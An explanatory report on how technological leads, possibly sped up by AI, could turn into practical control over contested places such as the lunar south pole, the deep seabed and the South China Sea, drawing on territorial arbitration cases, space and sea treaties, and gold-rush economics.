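# How AI-driven technological leads can become de facto control over contested resources and territory

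## What de facto control is and how a technological lead could produce it

NASA said in May 2026 that robotic drones might mark the perimeter of the base it plans to build near the Moon's south pole (PBS, *NASA shares plans to construct moon base*, 2026). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars national appropriation, so no state may make that ground its own by claim, use or occupation.

De facto control is the practical ability to use a place or resource and decide who else may use it, whether or not the law grants it. Formal sovereignty is a state's legally recognised authority over territory. In most of the world the same state has both, as France does in Brittany. Control can exist without recognised sovereignty in places that nobody owns, such as orbit, the Moon and the deep seabed, and in places that several states claim, such as the reefs of the South China Sea. Control of such places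 has always depended partly on technology, since a state must be able to reach a reef or an orbit before it can hold one. Artificial intelligence (AI) could let one state or company get unusually far ahead of the rest, in AI itself or in technologies that AI speeds up, before anyone has agreed on rules. The evidence for this is mostly argument and early observation, and a lead that seems to come from AI may owe more to rockets, dredgers or money.

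### Ability, right and denial

*A Theory of Access* (Ribot and Peluso, 2003) makes a similar distinction for natural resources, defining access as the ability to benefit from a thing and property as the right to benefit from it. A coastal state with legal title to a fishing ground but no patrol boats has property without much access, while a foreign fleet that fishes there at night has access without property. The fleet would have de facto control only if it could also decide who else fishes there.

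An allocation regime is a set of accepted rules that decide who may use a resource and on what terms. Where one exists, those who are able to use the resource tend to also have the right to use it. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and the positions of satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

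Control also differs from denial, an old distinction in naval thought. Denial means stopping others from using a place without being able to use or hold it oneself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Getting Sea Control Right*, the stronger fleet traditionally sought command of the sea, which meant using the sea routes freely while denying them completely to the enemy. A weaker fleet can aim for denial alone, but according to the Sri Lanka Navy's maritime doctrine, achieving it does not necessarily give that fleet control. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, adds that strategists have inherited one idea of denial from the theory of coercion and another from the theory of control, and that neglecting the difference has confused discussion of the South China Sea.

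Denying rivals the use of a territory may also be cheaper than controlling it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, judges that building and operating a swarm of drones currently costs much less than protecting against one. If that holds, AI may help states deny territory to one another before it helps any of them control it.

### Places, flows and infrastructure

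Controlling a place, such as a reef or a crater rim, requires people or machines on the spot, but flows of minerals, energy and data can be controlled from far away. The G7 governments, for example, enforced their price cap on Russian seaborne oil through access to shipping, finance and insurance, without occupying any oilfields. An older example is the concession, a contract by which a state lets a company extract its oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil companies gained control over whole territories in this way without having sovereign territory of their own, and compares them with the firms that now sell AI systems to governments. Producing states later nationalised much of that oil, so the companies' control lasted only as long as those states tolerated it.

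An actor controls infrastructure when others cannot work without its relays, ports, fuel depots, navigation signals or data centres. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an opinion essay, predicts that this will be the main form of power between the Earth and the Moon: "Jurisdiction will flow to whoever maintains the data feeds and controls the schedules." The essay argues by analogy with satellite navigation, undersea cables and marine insurers, which all constrain people who never voted for them. But a relay operator that abuses its customers gives them a reason to build a second relay. The longer that would take, the more control the operator has.

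### Five steps from a lead to control

A technological lead is the time or performance gap between one actor's usable technology and its nearest rival's. To turn a lead into settled control of a resource or territory, the actor must get there (reach), stay there (presence) and keep others out (exclusion), and the others must stop contesting its control (acceptance). An actor can fail at any of these steps, or fail to gain the lead at all.

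A lead usually ends through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its leader to others by trade, copying, theft or independent work. It can also end by force. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of how states compete over AI, cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as one way to affect a rival's position. Physical limits can also constrain a lead. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a region may meet every legal requirement and still lack the energy, cooling and network links to run AI at scale.

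The ability to reach contested territory depends largely on machinery that AI does not supply. In May 2026 a New Glenn, a heavy rocket built by the American company Blue Origin, exploded during a test firing. The company hopes to launch again by early 2027, according to *NASA evaluates meteor strike hazards in plans for permanent Moon base* (2026). Blue Origin's landers are due to carry NASA's first new Moon rovers, which need a rocket to get there however good their software is.

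Whoever establishes a presence must then pay to maintain it. Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan* puts the price of the American base at $30 billion over 11 years, with 79 launches and 73 landers. Asteroid strikes could also damage a base. A building-sized asteroid hit the Moon in 2024 and left a crater about 222 metres wide, and smaller strikes are far more common.

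Excluding a rival depends on its will as well as its equipment. Exclusion often starts with a fait accompli, in which one side takes something and leaves the other to accept the loss or escalate. This fails if the rival escalates, or if it establishes its own presence nearby without escalating. Even overwhelming strength does not ensure exclusion everywhere. In *Command of the Commons* (2003), Posen argued that American forces commanded the shared spaces of sea, air and space, but he still expected them to meet resistance in what he called contested zones.

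Other states can withhold acceptance for decades with little more than diplomatic notes. They have a reason to keep objecting, because the law may treat a state's silence or inaction as consent to another's claim, which is called acquiescence. Carlos Garcia-Galan, who runs the Moon base programme, told reporters that once permanent infrastructure is in place, NASA will be able to say "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up". He was describing presence, and acceptance would have to come from China and all other states.

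### What the rules already settle

How hard it is to win acceptance depends partly on what rules exist. National ownership is ruled out at the lunar south pole, but no accepted rule decides which of two expeditions gets a particular sunlit ridge or icy crater. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for activity on the Moon, provide for safety zones, areas around a space activity in which other operators should avoid harmful interference. NASA and China have neither formally discussed safety zones nor jointly approved them, according to an Ars Technica report, *NASA takes steps toward building Moon Base, including discussing a "perimeter"* (2026). Private bodies have begun to offer their own methods. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Radius Framework* draws three rings around each operation to work out where neighbours must coordinate, though no operator has to adopt it.

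Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the deep seabed beyond national waters. The United States never joined the convention and claims the right to issue its own permits for mining there under a 1980 US law.

In parts of the South China Sea, the rule is clear and China defies it. In 2016, an arbitral tribunal under the same convention found that China's claim to historic rights over the resources of most of that sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling and kept its ships and artificial islands in place. An actor in that position can stay for as long as it can pay to, but it is breaking an existing rule, whereas the practices of the first operator at a lunar crater may become the rule.

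### How AI could widen a lead

Much of the argument concerns AI more capable than today's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses one of several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Neither definition covers physical tasks such as launching a rocket or pouring concrete, so achieving AGI would not by itself give anyone reach or presence.

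One gauge of AI capability in late 2026 is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In early 2025 the usual estimate was that time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), and warned in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even so, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for the first general AI system back, from mid-2030 in February 2025 to October 2032 in the site's question list of July 2026.

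AI could widen a lead by speeding up research, by making autonomous labour cheaper in remote places, by improving sensing and prospecting, and by quickening military decisions. The research argument is the most developed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI as an addition to the world's supply of researchers and uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

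A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which the paper sets at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of effort, so 4% annual growth in research effort yields 1.25% annual growth in technology. Fitting a century of progress at this rate into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which in the model produces more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

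Experiments could slow this progress, because they take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones. The paper argues that rapid progress in mathematics, computing and fields that rely heavily on simulation could raise the average, and that abundant research effort would go into choosing better experiments. It also tests a less favourable version of the model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. The ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth to just under 20% a year. A tenfold speed-up requires 15%, but the estimate does not account for ideas becoming harder to find, and the paper concedes that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. This doubt matters a good deal for control of territory, because engineers have to build and test physical equipment such as rockets, dredgers and mining machines.

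Faster research would also turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in technology. If research ran at ten times the usual pace, a rival one year behind would lack technology that would once have taken ten years to develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. But the rival in this example would still be only one year behind, so the leader would have only that year to reach and occupy a contested resource or territory.

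Cheaper autonomous labour can reduce the cost of maintaining a presence in remote places, where people need food, shelter and a way home, and on the Moon, where they also need air. Wall (2026) reports in *Artemis moon base will cover 'hundreds of square miles' with hopping drones* that NASA's next rovers will be able to operate without a crew, land before the astronauts and meet them at their landing site. Transport limits the savings, as NASA is paying about $220 million for each rover and $234 million for each delivery.

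An actor with better sensing can choose sites while others are still surveying. NASA's *What Is the Moon Base?* describes two rovers that will look for water ice, VIPER in 2027 and the nuclear-powered PROMISE, which NASA aims to launch by late 2028. Four autonomous drones should also be mapping terrain and looking for useful resources by the end of 2028, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NASA готує розвідку Місяця* ("NASA prepares to scout the Moon"). AI's contribution to these capabilities is hard to isolate. For example, Lester's *Nasa navigation tech trial paves the way for safer lunar landings* describes a landing system that maps the ground from laser and other sensor data during descent and diverts the craft if the target looks hazardous. The system passed drone trials in the Mojave Desert in August 2026, but it took almost a decade to develop, so work on it began well before the current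 generation of AI models.

Faster military decisions would help mostly with exclusion. A force whose software sorts sensor data, picks out an approaching vessel and proposes a response can act while its opponent is still working out what it has seen. But it gets the full speed only if commanders stop checking the software, because human thought does not speed up with the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times faster and ends in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier decision. Faster reactions may help a navy hold a reef more firmly, but they may also lead it to start a war over the reef by mistake.

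### Moving first

An actor with a technological lead is tempted to act early. First-mover advantage is what an actor gains by acting before its rivals. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a study by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas for the American research organisation RAND, measures that gain against what the actor would have had by waiting, whereas people usually compare the first mover with its adversary. The study also distinguishes four moves that military planners tend to treat as the same.

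| First to… | Aim | Time to achieve it | Example in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovate and invest | Shape technology and methods of war, or build a long-term capability advantage | Years to decades | GPS satellite navigation |
| reveal | Deter by showing a capability that was secret | Months to years | Russian and American anti-satellite weapons |
| maneuver | Deter, or gain a better position if deterrence fails | Days to months | American surveillance satellites that approach other satellites |
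| employ | Deny, degrade or disable the adversary's use of space | Hours to days | Listed only as "notional"; whether real cases exist depends on what counts as employment |

The study is about weapons, but its reasoning also applies to occupying a resource, which fits best under the category of maneuver. A rival learns from a visible first move and can use that knowledge to choose its reply. Sometimes the reply suits the first mover, and sometimes the rival's extra knowledge is worth more than the head start. McClintock and colleagues give examples of advantages that shrank over time. Adversaries learned to jam GPS cheaply, if only locally, and after the United States revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, Russia and China developed similar capabilities and ways to make the American ones less effective. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded as a first strike but united the United States.

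Suppose an operator could put a power station on a sunlit lunar ridge in 2030, and its nearest rival could not arrive before 2036. The operator could wait until 2035 and still take the ridge, probably with better equipment, so landing in 2030 would not improve its chances of possessing it. If the rival were due in 2031, landing in 2030 might decide who gets the ridge.

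## What treaties, courts and state practice make of control

A century ago, the operator that landed first on an empty ridge could have won it for its government. Lawyers called land that belonged to no state *terra nullius*, and a state acquired it by occupation, which meant taking possession with the intention to rule. In remote places, tribunals accepted very little possession as enough. Governments have since written treaties that bar states from acquiring territory this way in Antarctica, in space and on the deep seabed.

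### How occupation became title

The Berlin conference of 1884–85 produced an early treaty standard for occupation. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists 14 participating states, none of them African. The treaty, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference*, required a signatory that took new land on the African coast to notify the others (Article 34) and to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and any agreed freedom of trade (Article 35).

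These duties never covered the interior, where European powers often claimed land without showing effective occupation, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. Craven notes in *Between law and history* that legal accounts of the period give the conference great weight, while historians have often doubted its importance. The rules also dealt only with rivalry between colonisers, who treated inhabited land as open to whichever of them organised it first. In a 1975 case about Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice advised that land whose peoples had social and political organisation had not been *terra nullius*.

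The award that lawyers cite most often concerns Palmas, or Miangas, a small inhabited island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, in a treaty whose boundary lines enclosed the island. After an American general visited in 1906, the United States learned that the Netherlands considered Palmas Dutch. The two governments chose a single arbitrator, the Swiss lawyer Max Huber, whose reasoning appears in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928).

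The United States argued that Spain had discovered the island in the sixteenth century, that a treaty of 1648 had recognised Spain's title, and that the island belonged geographically to the Philippines. Huber held that geographical closeness gave no title. He held that discovery gave at most an "inchoate" title, a provisional right that a state had to complete by effective occupation within a reasonable time, which Spain had never done. He added that even if discovery alone had given full sovereignty in the sixteenth century, its holder had to maintain that sovereignty by the stricter standards of later law.

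The Dutch relied on a "continuous and peaceful display" of state authority, which Huber held was as good as a title. "Peaceful" meant peaceful in relation to other states. He reasoned that a sovereign has the exclusive right to act as a state in its territory and, in return, must protect the rights of other states and their nationals there. A state that only keeps others out does not perform that duty, so on this view it cannot acquire title by exclusion alone.

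The Dutch evidence was thin. A Dutch official who went to Palmas in November 1895 believed he was the first colonial official to do so. The Netherlands submitted a list of 88 islanders who owed one florin each in tax, a report that an official had presented the island's headman with a Dutch coat of arms in 1896, and the log of a patrol ship that called twice in 1898. Huber admitted "considerable gaps" in the evidence for the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but he thought nobody could expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island. He would have found for the Netherlands on the ships' visits, the flag and the coat of arms alone, because the beginnings of an occupation outweighed an old sighting that nobody had followed up.

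Clipperton, an uninhabited Pacific atoll roughly a thousand kilometres from Mexico, required even less. In November 1858 a French naval lieutenant drew up a proclamation of sovereignty on board a merchant ship about half a mile offshore. A few of the crew managed to land, and the ship left three days later, leaving no sign of sovereignty. The French consulate in Honolulu published the declaration in a local newspaper. France then did nothing visible on the island until 1897, when its navy found three people collecting guano for a San Francisco company. A Mexican gunboat arrived the following month and raised the Mexican flag.

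King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy agreed in 1909 to arbitrate the dispute between France and Mexico over Clipperton Island, and decided it in January 1931. A German law journal printed the award as *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933). He required actual possession, which ordinarily meant an organisation on the spot that could make the state's rights respected. But if a territory was completely uninhabited, and was at the state's absolute and undisputed disposal from the moment the state first appeared there, that first appearance completed the occupation. France had not lost Clipperton by neglecting it, because it had never intended to abandon it. Mexico had meanwhile garrisoned the island and later abandoned it (Sellares, 2021), but French title dated from 1858.

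The Greenland case concerned how far a state's claim could extend beyond the places it had settled. Denmark's colonies lay mostly on the west coast. In June 1931 a group of Norwegians occupied part of the east coast, and on 10 July Norway proclaimed its sovereignty there and gave two men police powers. Denmark took the dispute to the world court at The Hague, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The judgment of April 1933, which WorldCourts publishes in full, required a state claiming sovereignty to show both the intention and will to act as sovereign and some actual exercise or display of authority.

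On the second requirement, the judges observed that earlier tribunals had often accepted "very little in the way of the actual exercise of sovereign rights" if the other state could not show a better claim, especially in thinly populated country. Most of Denmark's evidence was on paper. It included eighteenth-century trade ordinances covering all of Greenland, a long series of treaties in which other states agreed to exclude Greenland, and an 1863 concession giving an Englishman named Tayler exclusive rights to trade, hunt and mine on the east coast. No state had disputed the Danish claim until 1921. The court found that Denmark had sovereignty over the whole island. Two days later Norway revoked a separate claim to the south-eastern coast, according to an order of the Permanent Court of International Justice (1933). Cavell calls the ruling ground-breaking because lawyers since the eighteenth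 century had thought a state needed settlement and extensive administration to acquire new land.

France had reached Clipperton and Denmark had legislated for eastern Greenland, but neither had much presence there, and France had excluded nobody for decades. Mexico and Norway both put men ashore but lost to France and Denmark, whose earlier claims no other state had contested. A technological lead helps a state most before others contest its claim, since rivals that cannot reach a place have less reason to claim it, and even modest acts of authority go unchallenged.

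The states in these cases used ships and trading posts, but an autonomous machine might also have been enough. The Clipperton reasoning did not require a resident, so a state that lands a robot and publishes a declaration has arguably done as much as the French lieutenant did. No tribunal has ruled on the point. If the old law still applied to the Moon, AI could make occupation much easier.

### Silence and timing

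Spain's acquiescence counted strongly against it in the Palmas case. Huber found no recorded protest against Dutch authority over the island between 1666 and 1906, and held that Spain would have forfeited even treaty rights by acquiescing. The Dutch government had also stayed silent when the United States sent it the 1898 treaty with Spain, raising no objection to the boundary lines. But Huber held that the Netherlands could not lose territory through this silence while it was displaying sovereignty there.

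A state can also lose its case through what its officials say. In July 1919, when Norway wanted Danish support for its own claim to Spitsbergen, its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that Norway "would not make any difficulties" over Denmark's plans for Greenland. Norway later refused to confirm this in writing. The Greenland judges held that Ihlen's reply bound Norway, though they did not read it as recognition that Denmark was already sovereign.

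The International Court of Justice went further in 2008, when it awarded Singapore a rock called Pedra Branca that had once belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia. Britain and then Singapore had run a lighthouse there, investigated shipwrecks and controlled visits, including those by Malaysian officials. Malaysia had not objected, and in 1953 a senior Johor official had written that Johor did not claim ownership. In a dissent quoted in the legal blog post *rules for acquisition of territory* (2012), Judge Dugard argued that one test should govern every title based on long control, including cases of acquiescence. He took the test from a 1998 award between Eritrea and Yemen, which required an intentional, continuous and peaceful display of power, allowing for the nature of the territory and the size of its population.

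Pedra Branca is good evidence that control can become sovereignty even against an earlier owner, but the outcome depended on that owner's conduct. Nigeria lost a similar argument in 2002. It had provided schools, clinics and local government in villages on Cameroon's side of Lake Chad, but the court held that these acts could not displace Cameroon's title because Cameroon had never consented to losing it.

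A state gains little title by building after a dispute arises, even if it can build ten times faster than its rival. Tribunals assess the parties' rights as of a "critical date", which was 1898 for Palmas, when Spain ceded the Philippines, and 10 July 1931 for Greenland. They generally disregard later acts unless those acts continue earlier ones in the normal way and do not serve to improve a party's legal position. China began building islands in the Spratlys in late 2013, decades after the dispute over who owned them arose.

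### Law that followed the drill

Technology changed the law more directly at sea. In September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coasts as subject to its jurisdiction and control. The shelf is the relatively shallow seabed that slopes away from the land. Truman cited the world's need for new sources of petroleum and said that technical progress had made these resources usable or soon would. He claimed no authority over the waters above. Two years later the American company Kerr-McGee drilled the first productive oil well out of sight of land, in about six metres of water.

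Other coastal states soon made similar claims, and in 1958 governments wrote the idea into the Convention on the Continental Shelf. The convention defined the shelf as the seabed next to the coast down to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, to where the depth of the water "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources". Each improvement in drilling could therefore move a legal boundary outwards. Read literally, the definition could eventually have allowed coastal states to divide the whole ocean floor between them.

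Drilling technology affected how much seabed a coastal state could claim, but geography determined which state held the rights. A lead in drilling therefore did not entitle a country to drill off other countries' coasts. Under Article 2 of the convention, a coastal state's rights did not depend on occupation or proclamation, and if it chose not to exploit its shelf, nobody else could do so without its express consent. A coastal country with no drilling rigs gained the same rights as the United States.

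Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly in 1967 that the open-ended definition would let technically advanced states take over the deep seabed. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention dropped the exploitability test. A state's shelf now extends to 200 nautical miles regardless of depth. If the continent's submerged edge lies farther out, the state may claim up to that edge, within fixed limits, and submits the evidence to a commission of scientists.

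Truman's claim won acceptance partly because every coastal state could make the same one, including those that would need foreign companies to do the drilling. A state that used a technological lead to claim something only it could reach would be asking others to give up access without offering them anything similar.

### Treaties that separate control from title

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 most explicitly prevents states from gaining sovereignty through activity. Seven states had claimed parts of the continent, and three of those claims overlapped. Article IV leaves these claims as they were and provides that no activity while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim or create any right of sovereignty. The parties also agreed to make no new claims. The United States has kept a station at the South Pole since before the treaty without gaining any territory, and it reserves the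 right to make a claim based on its activity before the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty had no existing claims to freeze, so its Article II ban on national appropriation is simpler. The ban covers appropriation by use or occupation, the acts that earned title on Clipperton. On the usual reading, a company cannot avoid the ban just by acting privately, because Article VI makes governments responsible for their nationals' space activities and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities.

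Article VIII, however, leaves each state with jurisdiction and control over the objects it has registered and the people in them. A state can therefore apply its own law inside its Moon base without owning the ground beneath it. In *The Lunar Jurisdictional Trap*, an opinion piece for JURIST, Vishal Sharma calls the result a legal enclave. He gives the example of a lunar nuclear reactor that Russia plans to build by 2035 under a joint programme with China, and asks whether the ground under a Russian reactor run by AI would become an extension of Russian territory in practice.

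Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars a state from appropriating the ground under a reactor, whether a person or a program runs the reactor. Responsibility for damage is a harder problem. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a state pay for damage that its space object causes to another state's space objects only if someone was at fault, and fault may be hard to prove when an opaque AI system made the decision. A state harmed by a neighbour's autonomous base might therefore have little chance of compensation and good reason to stay away.

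Two other articles limit what the occupant of a base may do. Article IX requires states to act with due regard to the corresponding interests of others, and to consult before any activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference. Article XII opens installations on the Moon to other states' representatives on a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable advance notice. A state with no base of its own on the Moon may have trouble invoking reciprocity. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty is stricter, giving observers from the states with decision-making rights access to every station at any time.

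Governments did more than ban sovereignty over the deep seabed. Article 136 of the 1982 convention makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the "common heritage of mankind". No state or company may appropriate any part of it, and the International Seabed Authority acts for humanity as a whole. But a miner that works under the Authority's rules owns the minerals it recovers. The American permits mentioned earlier rest on the view that a state outside the convention does not need the Authority's permission.

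The convention also does not let states gain sea by building islands. Under Article 60, an artificial island has no territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles over which a coastal state is sovereign. Its builder may normally declare a safety zone of no more than 500 metres around it. Article 121 defines an island as naturally formed land that stays above water at high tide. A rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own gets no exclusive economic zone, the area of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls fishing, drilling and construction.

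These rules decided much of the case the Philippines won against China in 2016. The tribunal had no power to rule on who owned the reefs and rocks. It assessed each of them in its natural condition, before anyone had added sand or concrete, and found that none of the Spratlys generated an exclusive economic zone. A garrison of any size could not change this, because the presence of soldiers supplied from outside does not show that a place can support a community. In the Palmas case, by contrast, two visits by a patrol ship had counted towards sovereignty.

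Mischief Reef, where China had built a large base, was naturally under water at high tide. The tribunal held that no state could appropriate it and that it lay in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China had therefore violated Philippine rights by building there without permission. In terms of the five steps, China has reached the reef, established a presence on it and can keep others off the base, but the tribunal judged that it had no right to be there and that its presence gave it no claim to the surrounding waters. The award binds both parties, but the convention provides no force to carry it out.

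Force can no longer create legal title to territory that a state already owns. In 1928 Huber still listed conquest among the ways to acquire territory. The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force against another state's territory, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that states shall not recognise territorial gains made by force. The UN's International Law Commission restated this in 2001 as a duty not to recognise or help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic norms of international law.

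States sometimes break this rule. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019, although the Security Council had declared it null and void in 1981. The duty may also not cover a fait accompli achieved without violence. If a state uses a dredger or a robot to take a disputed place while nobody is there to resist, lawyers can argue about whether it has used force.

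### Whether extracting resources is appropriation

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out owning the Moon, but governments disagree about whether a miner may own ice dug from it. *Race for Space Law*, a pseudonymous essay by Ari, sets out two readings of the article. The narrower reading prevents states from claiming the Moon or another celestial body as territory, and the wider one also prevents anyone from owning the resources extracted. Ari finds some support for the wider reading in early drafts of the treaty.

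The United States takes the narrower view. A 2015 act of Congress entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the space resources they recover, and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords add that extracting resources does not "inherently constitute national appropriation". Ari counted 53 signatories in January 2025. Signing does not legally bind a state, but GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* argues that such national laws and agreements shape the accepted meaning of "appropriation" before any formal negotiation.

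China has passed no such law. Ari reports that it prefers to work through the United Nations and is sceptical of unilateral attempts to set precedents on a matter of global concern. Russia has condemned the Accords openly and China has done so unofficially, according to GIS Reports. Yet the two countries' planned lunar station is supposed to mine ice and helium-3, so China seems to object more to who writes the rules than to mining itself. Ari also cites experts who think China is unlikely to pass a law on space property, because it might restrict the state's own claim to valuable resources and data.

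Supporters of the American reading argue that Article I allows every state to use outer space, and that this right would mean little if nobody could keep what they collected. They often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning any of the ocean. But a deposit of ice, unlike fish, does not move or reproduce. An operator that mines an entire deposit takes everything that made the place valuable, even though it claims no sovereignty and its rivals are still free to visit.

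Past practice supports the American position only a little. The United States, the Soviet Union and China have brought back lunar samples and treated them as their own. In 1973 President Nixon had fragments of the Apollo samples sent to 135 foreign heads of state. Such conduct can become customary law if states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires it, but Ari doubts that Nixon acted on any such belief. It is also hard to predict how governments would react to mining by the tonne from how they treated small quantities of rock for scientists and diplomats.

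The 1979 Moon Agreement was an attempt to settle the matter by making lunar resources common heritage, with an international regime to govern their exploitation. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A compromise could resemble the seabed rules, under which a miner owns what it recovers but must hold a licence and share some of the benefits. Universal acceptance of private ownership of extracted ice would still leave much of the disagreement about space unresolved, because governments would have to decide who needs permission to mine and what a successful miner owes everyone else.

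### What control can still obtain

Control of empty land often becomes sovereignty if no rival has appeared, and control of owned land sometimes does if the owner stays silent. Control of the Moon, Antarctica or the deep seabed cannot become sovereignty while the treaties hold, and neither can control of a place whose owner keeps protesting. Early control is still valuable where it cannot bring title.

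The most obvious benefit of control is being able to use the territory or resource. Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974, and it remains the only state to recognise the republic that Turkish Cypriots declared there in 1983. Non-recognition has restricted the territory's trade and direct flights without ending Turkish control. A base on the Moon could extract ice for years while diplomats argued over whether it was entitled to, and a later ruling could not restore the ice.

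The first state to arrive can also make later arrivals work around it. A state that lands a power station on a small ridge does not own the ridge, but a second state that wants to land beside it has to show due regard for the station and may have to consult its operator. The first state must also consider the interests of others, but in practice it has only their plans to consider, while they have to work around equipment already in place. If the ridge has room for just one station, the first state can keep others off without claiming the ridge, as long as it can argue that it is using the ridge and not merely reserving it.

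Presence sometimes gives a state a formal say in the rules. Under Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty, a state that joins later takes part in decisions only while it conducts substantial scientific research there, for example by establishing a station. For the seabed, a resolution adopted alongside the 1982 convention reserved exploration areas for investors that had already spent at least $30 million on seabed mining. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union were among the first to register. Their early technical effort earned them protected rights, though not sovereignty, under a system designed to share the seabed with everyone.

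A leading state could withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice under Article XVI. No state has done so, and many lawyers think that the ban on national appropriation has become customary law, which would bind a state even after it left. A government that withdrew in order to claim lunar territory would also give every other government a year to object.

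## Economic models of who gets an unallocated resource

Economists who study property without law often start with the California gold rush. On 24 January 1848, James Marshall found gold while building a sawmill for John Sutter. Within three weeks, Mexico had ceded California to the United States, and the American military governor had abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. He could hardly have enforced new ones, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the gold fields.

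### Claims backed by guns

Sutter had the lead, reach and presence of a first mover, but he could not exclude anyone. His workers were already there, and he had agreed to pay the local Indians $200 a year in goods to respect his property. Based on that agreement, he and Marshall asked each miner for up to half of the gold he found. They later asked for a third, then gave up altogether in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay.

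*The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) tests what armed people do about scarce land when no government divides it. Land was still plentiful in 1848. The known gold fields soon covered more than 10,000 square miles, and a miner who felt crowded could move upstream. Umbeck found no agreement from that year giving anyone an exclusive right to a piece of land. By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people and good ground was scarce, so miners called meetings and divided it into claims.

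Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, and the miners had settled every one by majority vote. He attributed this to the fact that nearly every miner carried a gun. If miners are about equally skilled with guns, the larger group wins a fight, so the smaller group may as well accept the vote. On one river bar, the newcomers outnumbered the claim-holders and voted to cut each claim to forty feet, and the holders had to submit. In a 1981 article, *Might Makes Rights*, Umbeck extended the idea, arguing that a miner would accept a claim only if it was worth at least what he could take and hold by force. Native Californians, who were poorly armed, had no say in how the miners divided their land.

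The miners' control seems to have been worth nearly as much to them as legal ownership. Congress let them obtain title in 1866, but by 1867 they had done so for only four claims, and gold output stayed at $17 million to $18 million a year. By then, though, they were relying on courts as well as guns, because a state law of 1851 required California's courts to decide mining cases by the miners' own rules.

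Other historians think the claims were less secure than Umbeck suggested. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, accept that the codes limited violence but deny that they created secure property. Their earlier paper *Order Without Law?* describes the gold rush as a race for a small number of rich deposits, in which the codes covered the rights of claim-jumpers as much as those of claim-holders. At Jackass Gulch, for example, once there was enough water to work a claim, a miner who left his for five days without a good excuse lost it. As a result, miners faced constant insecurity and litigation. According to *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, the system worked because miners expected other claim-holders to stand up for themselves. They took disputes to arbitrators and accepted the decisions without enforcement.

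On either account, the miners divided the land fairly evenly because they were about equally dangerous to each other. If one party had a large technological lead, that would no longer be true.

### Races that waste the prize

Even a peaceful race can use up much of what the winner gains. Under the American homestead laws, settlers had reason to move onto land years before farming it was profitable, because someone else would take it if they waited. The reference chapter *Original Assignment of Private Property* lists Anderson and Hill (1990, *The Race for Property Rights*) among several economists who criticise first possession as inefficient. Allen (2020) makes the strongest claim, that every allocation by first possession leads to "full dissipation at the margin", meaning that the last entrant gains nothing from the race, though faster or more efficient entrants may still gain.

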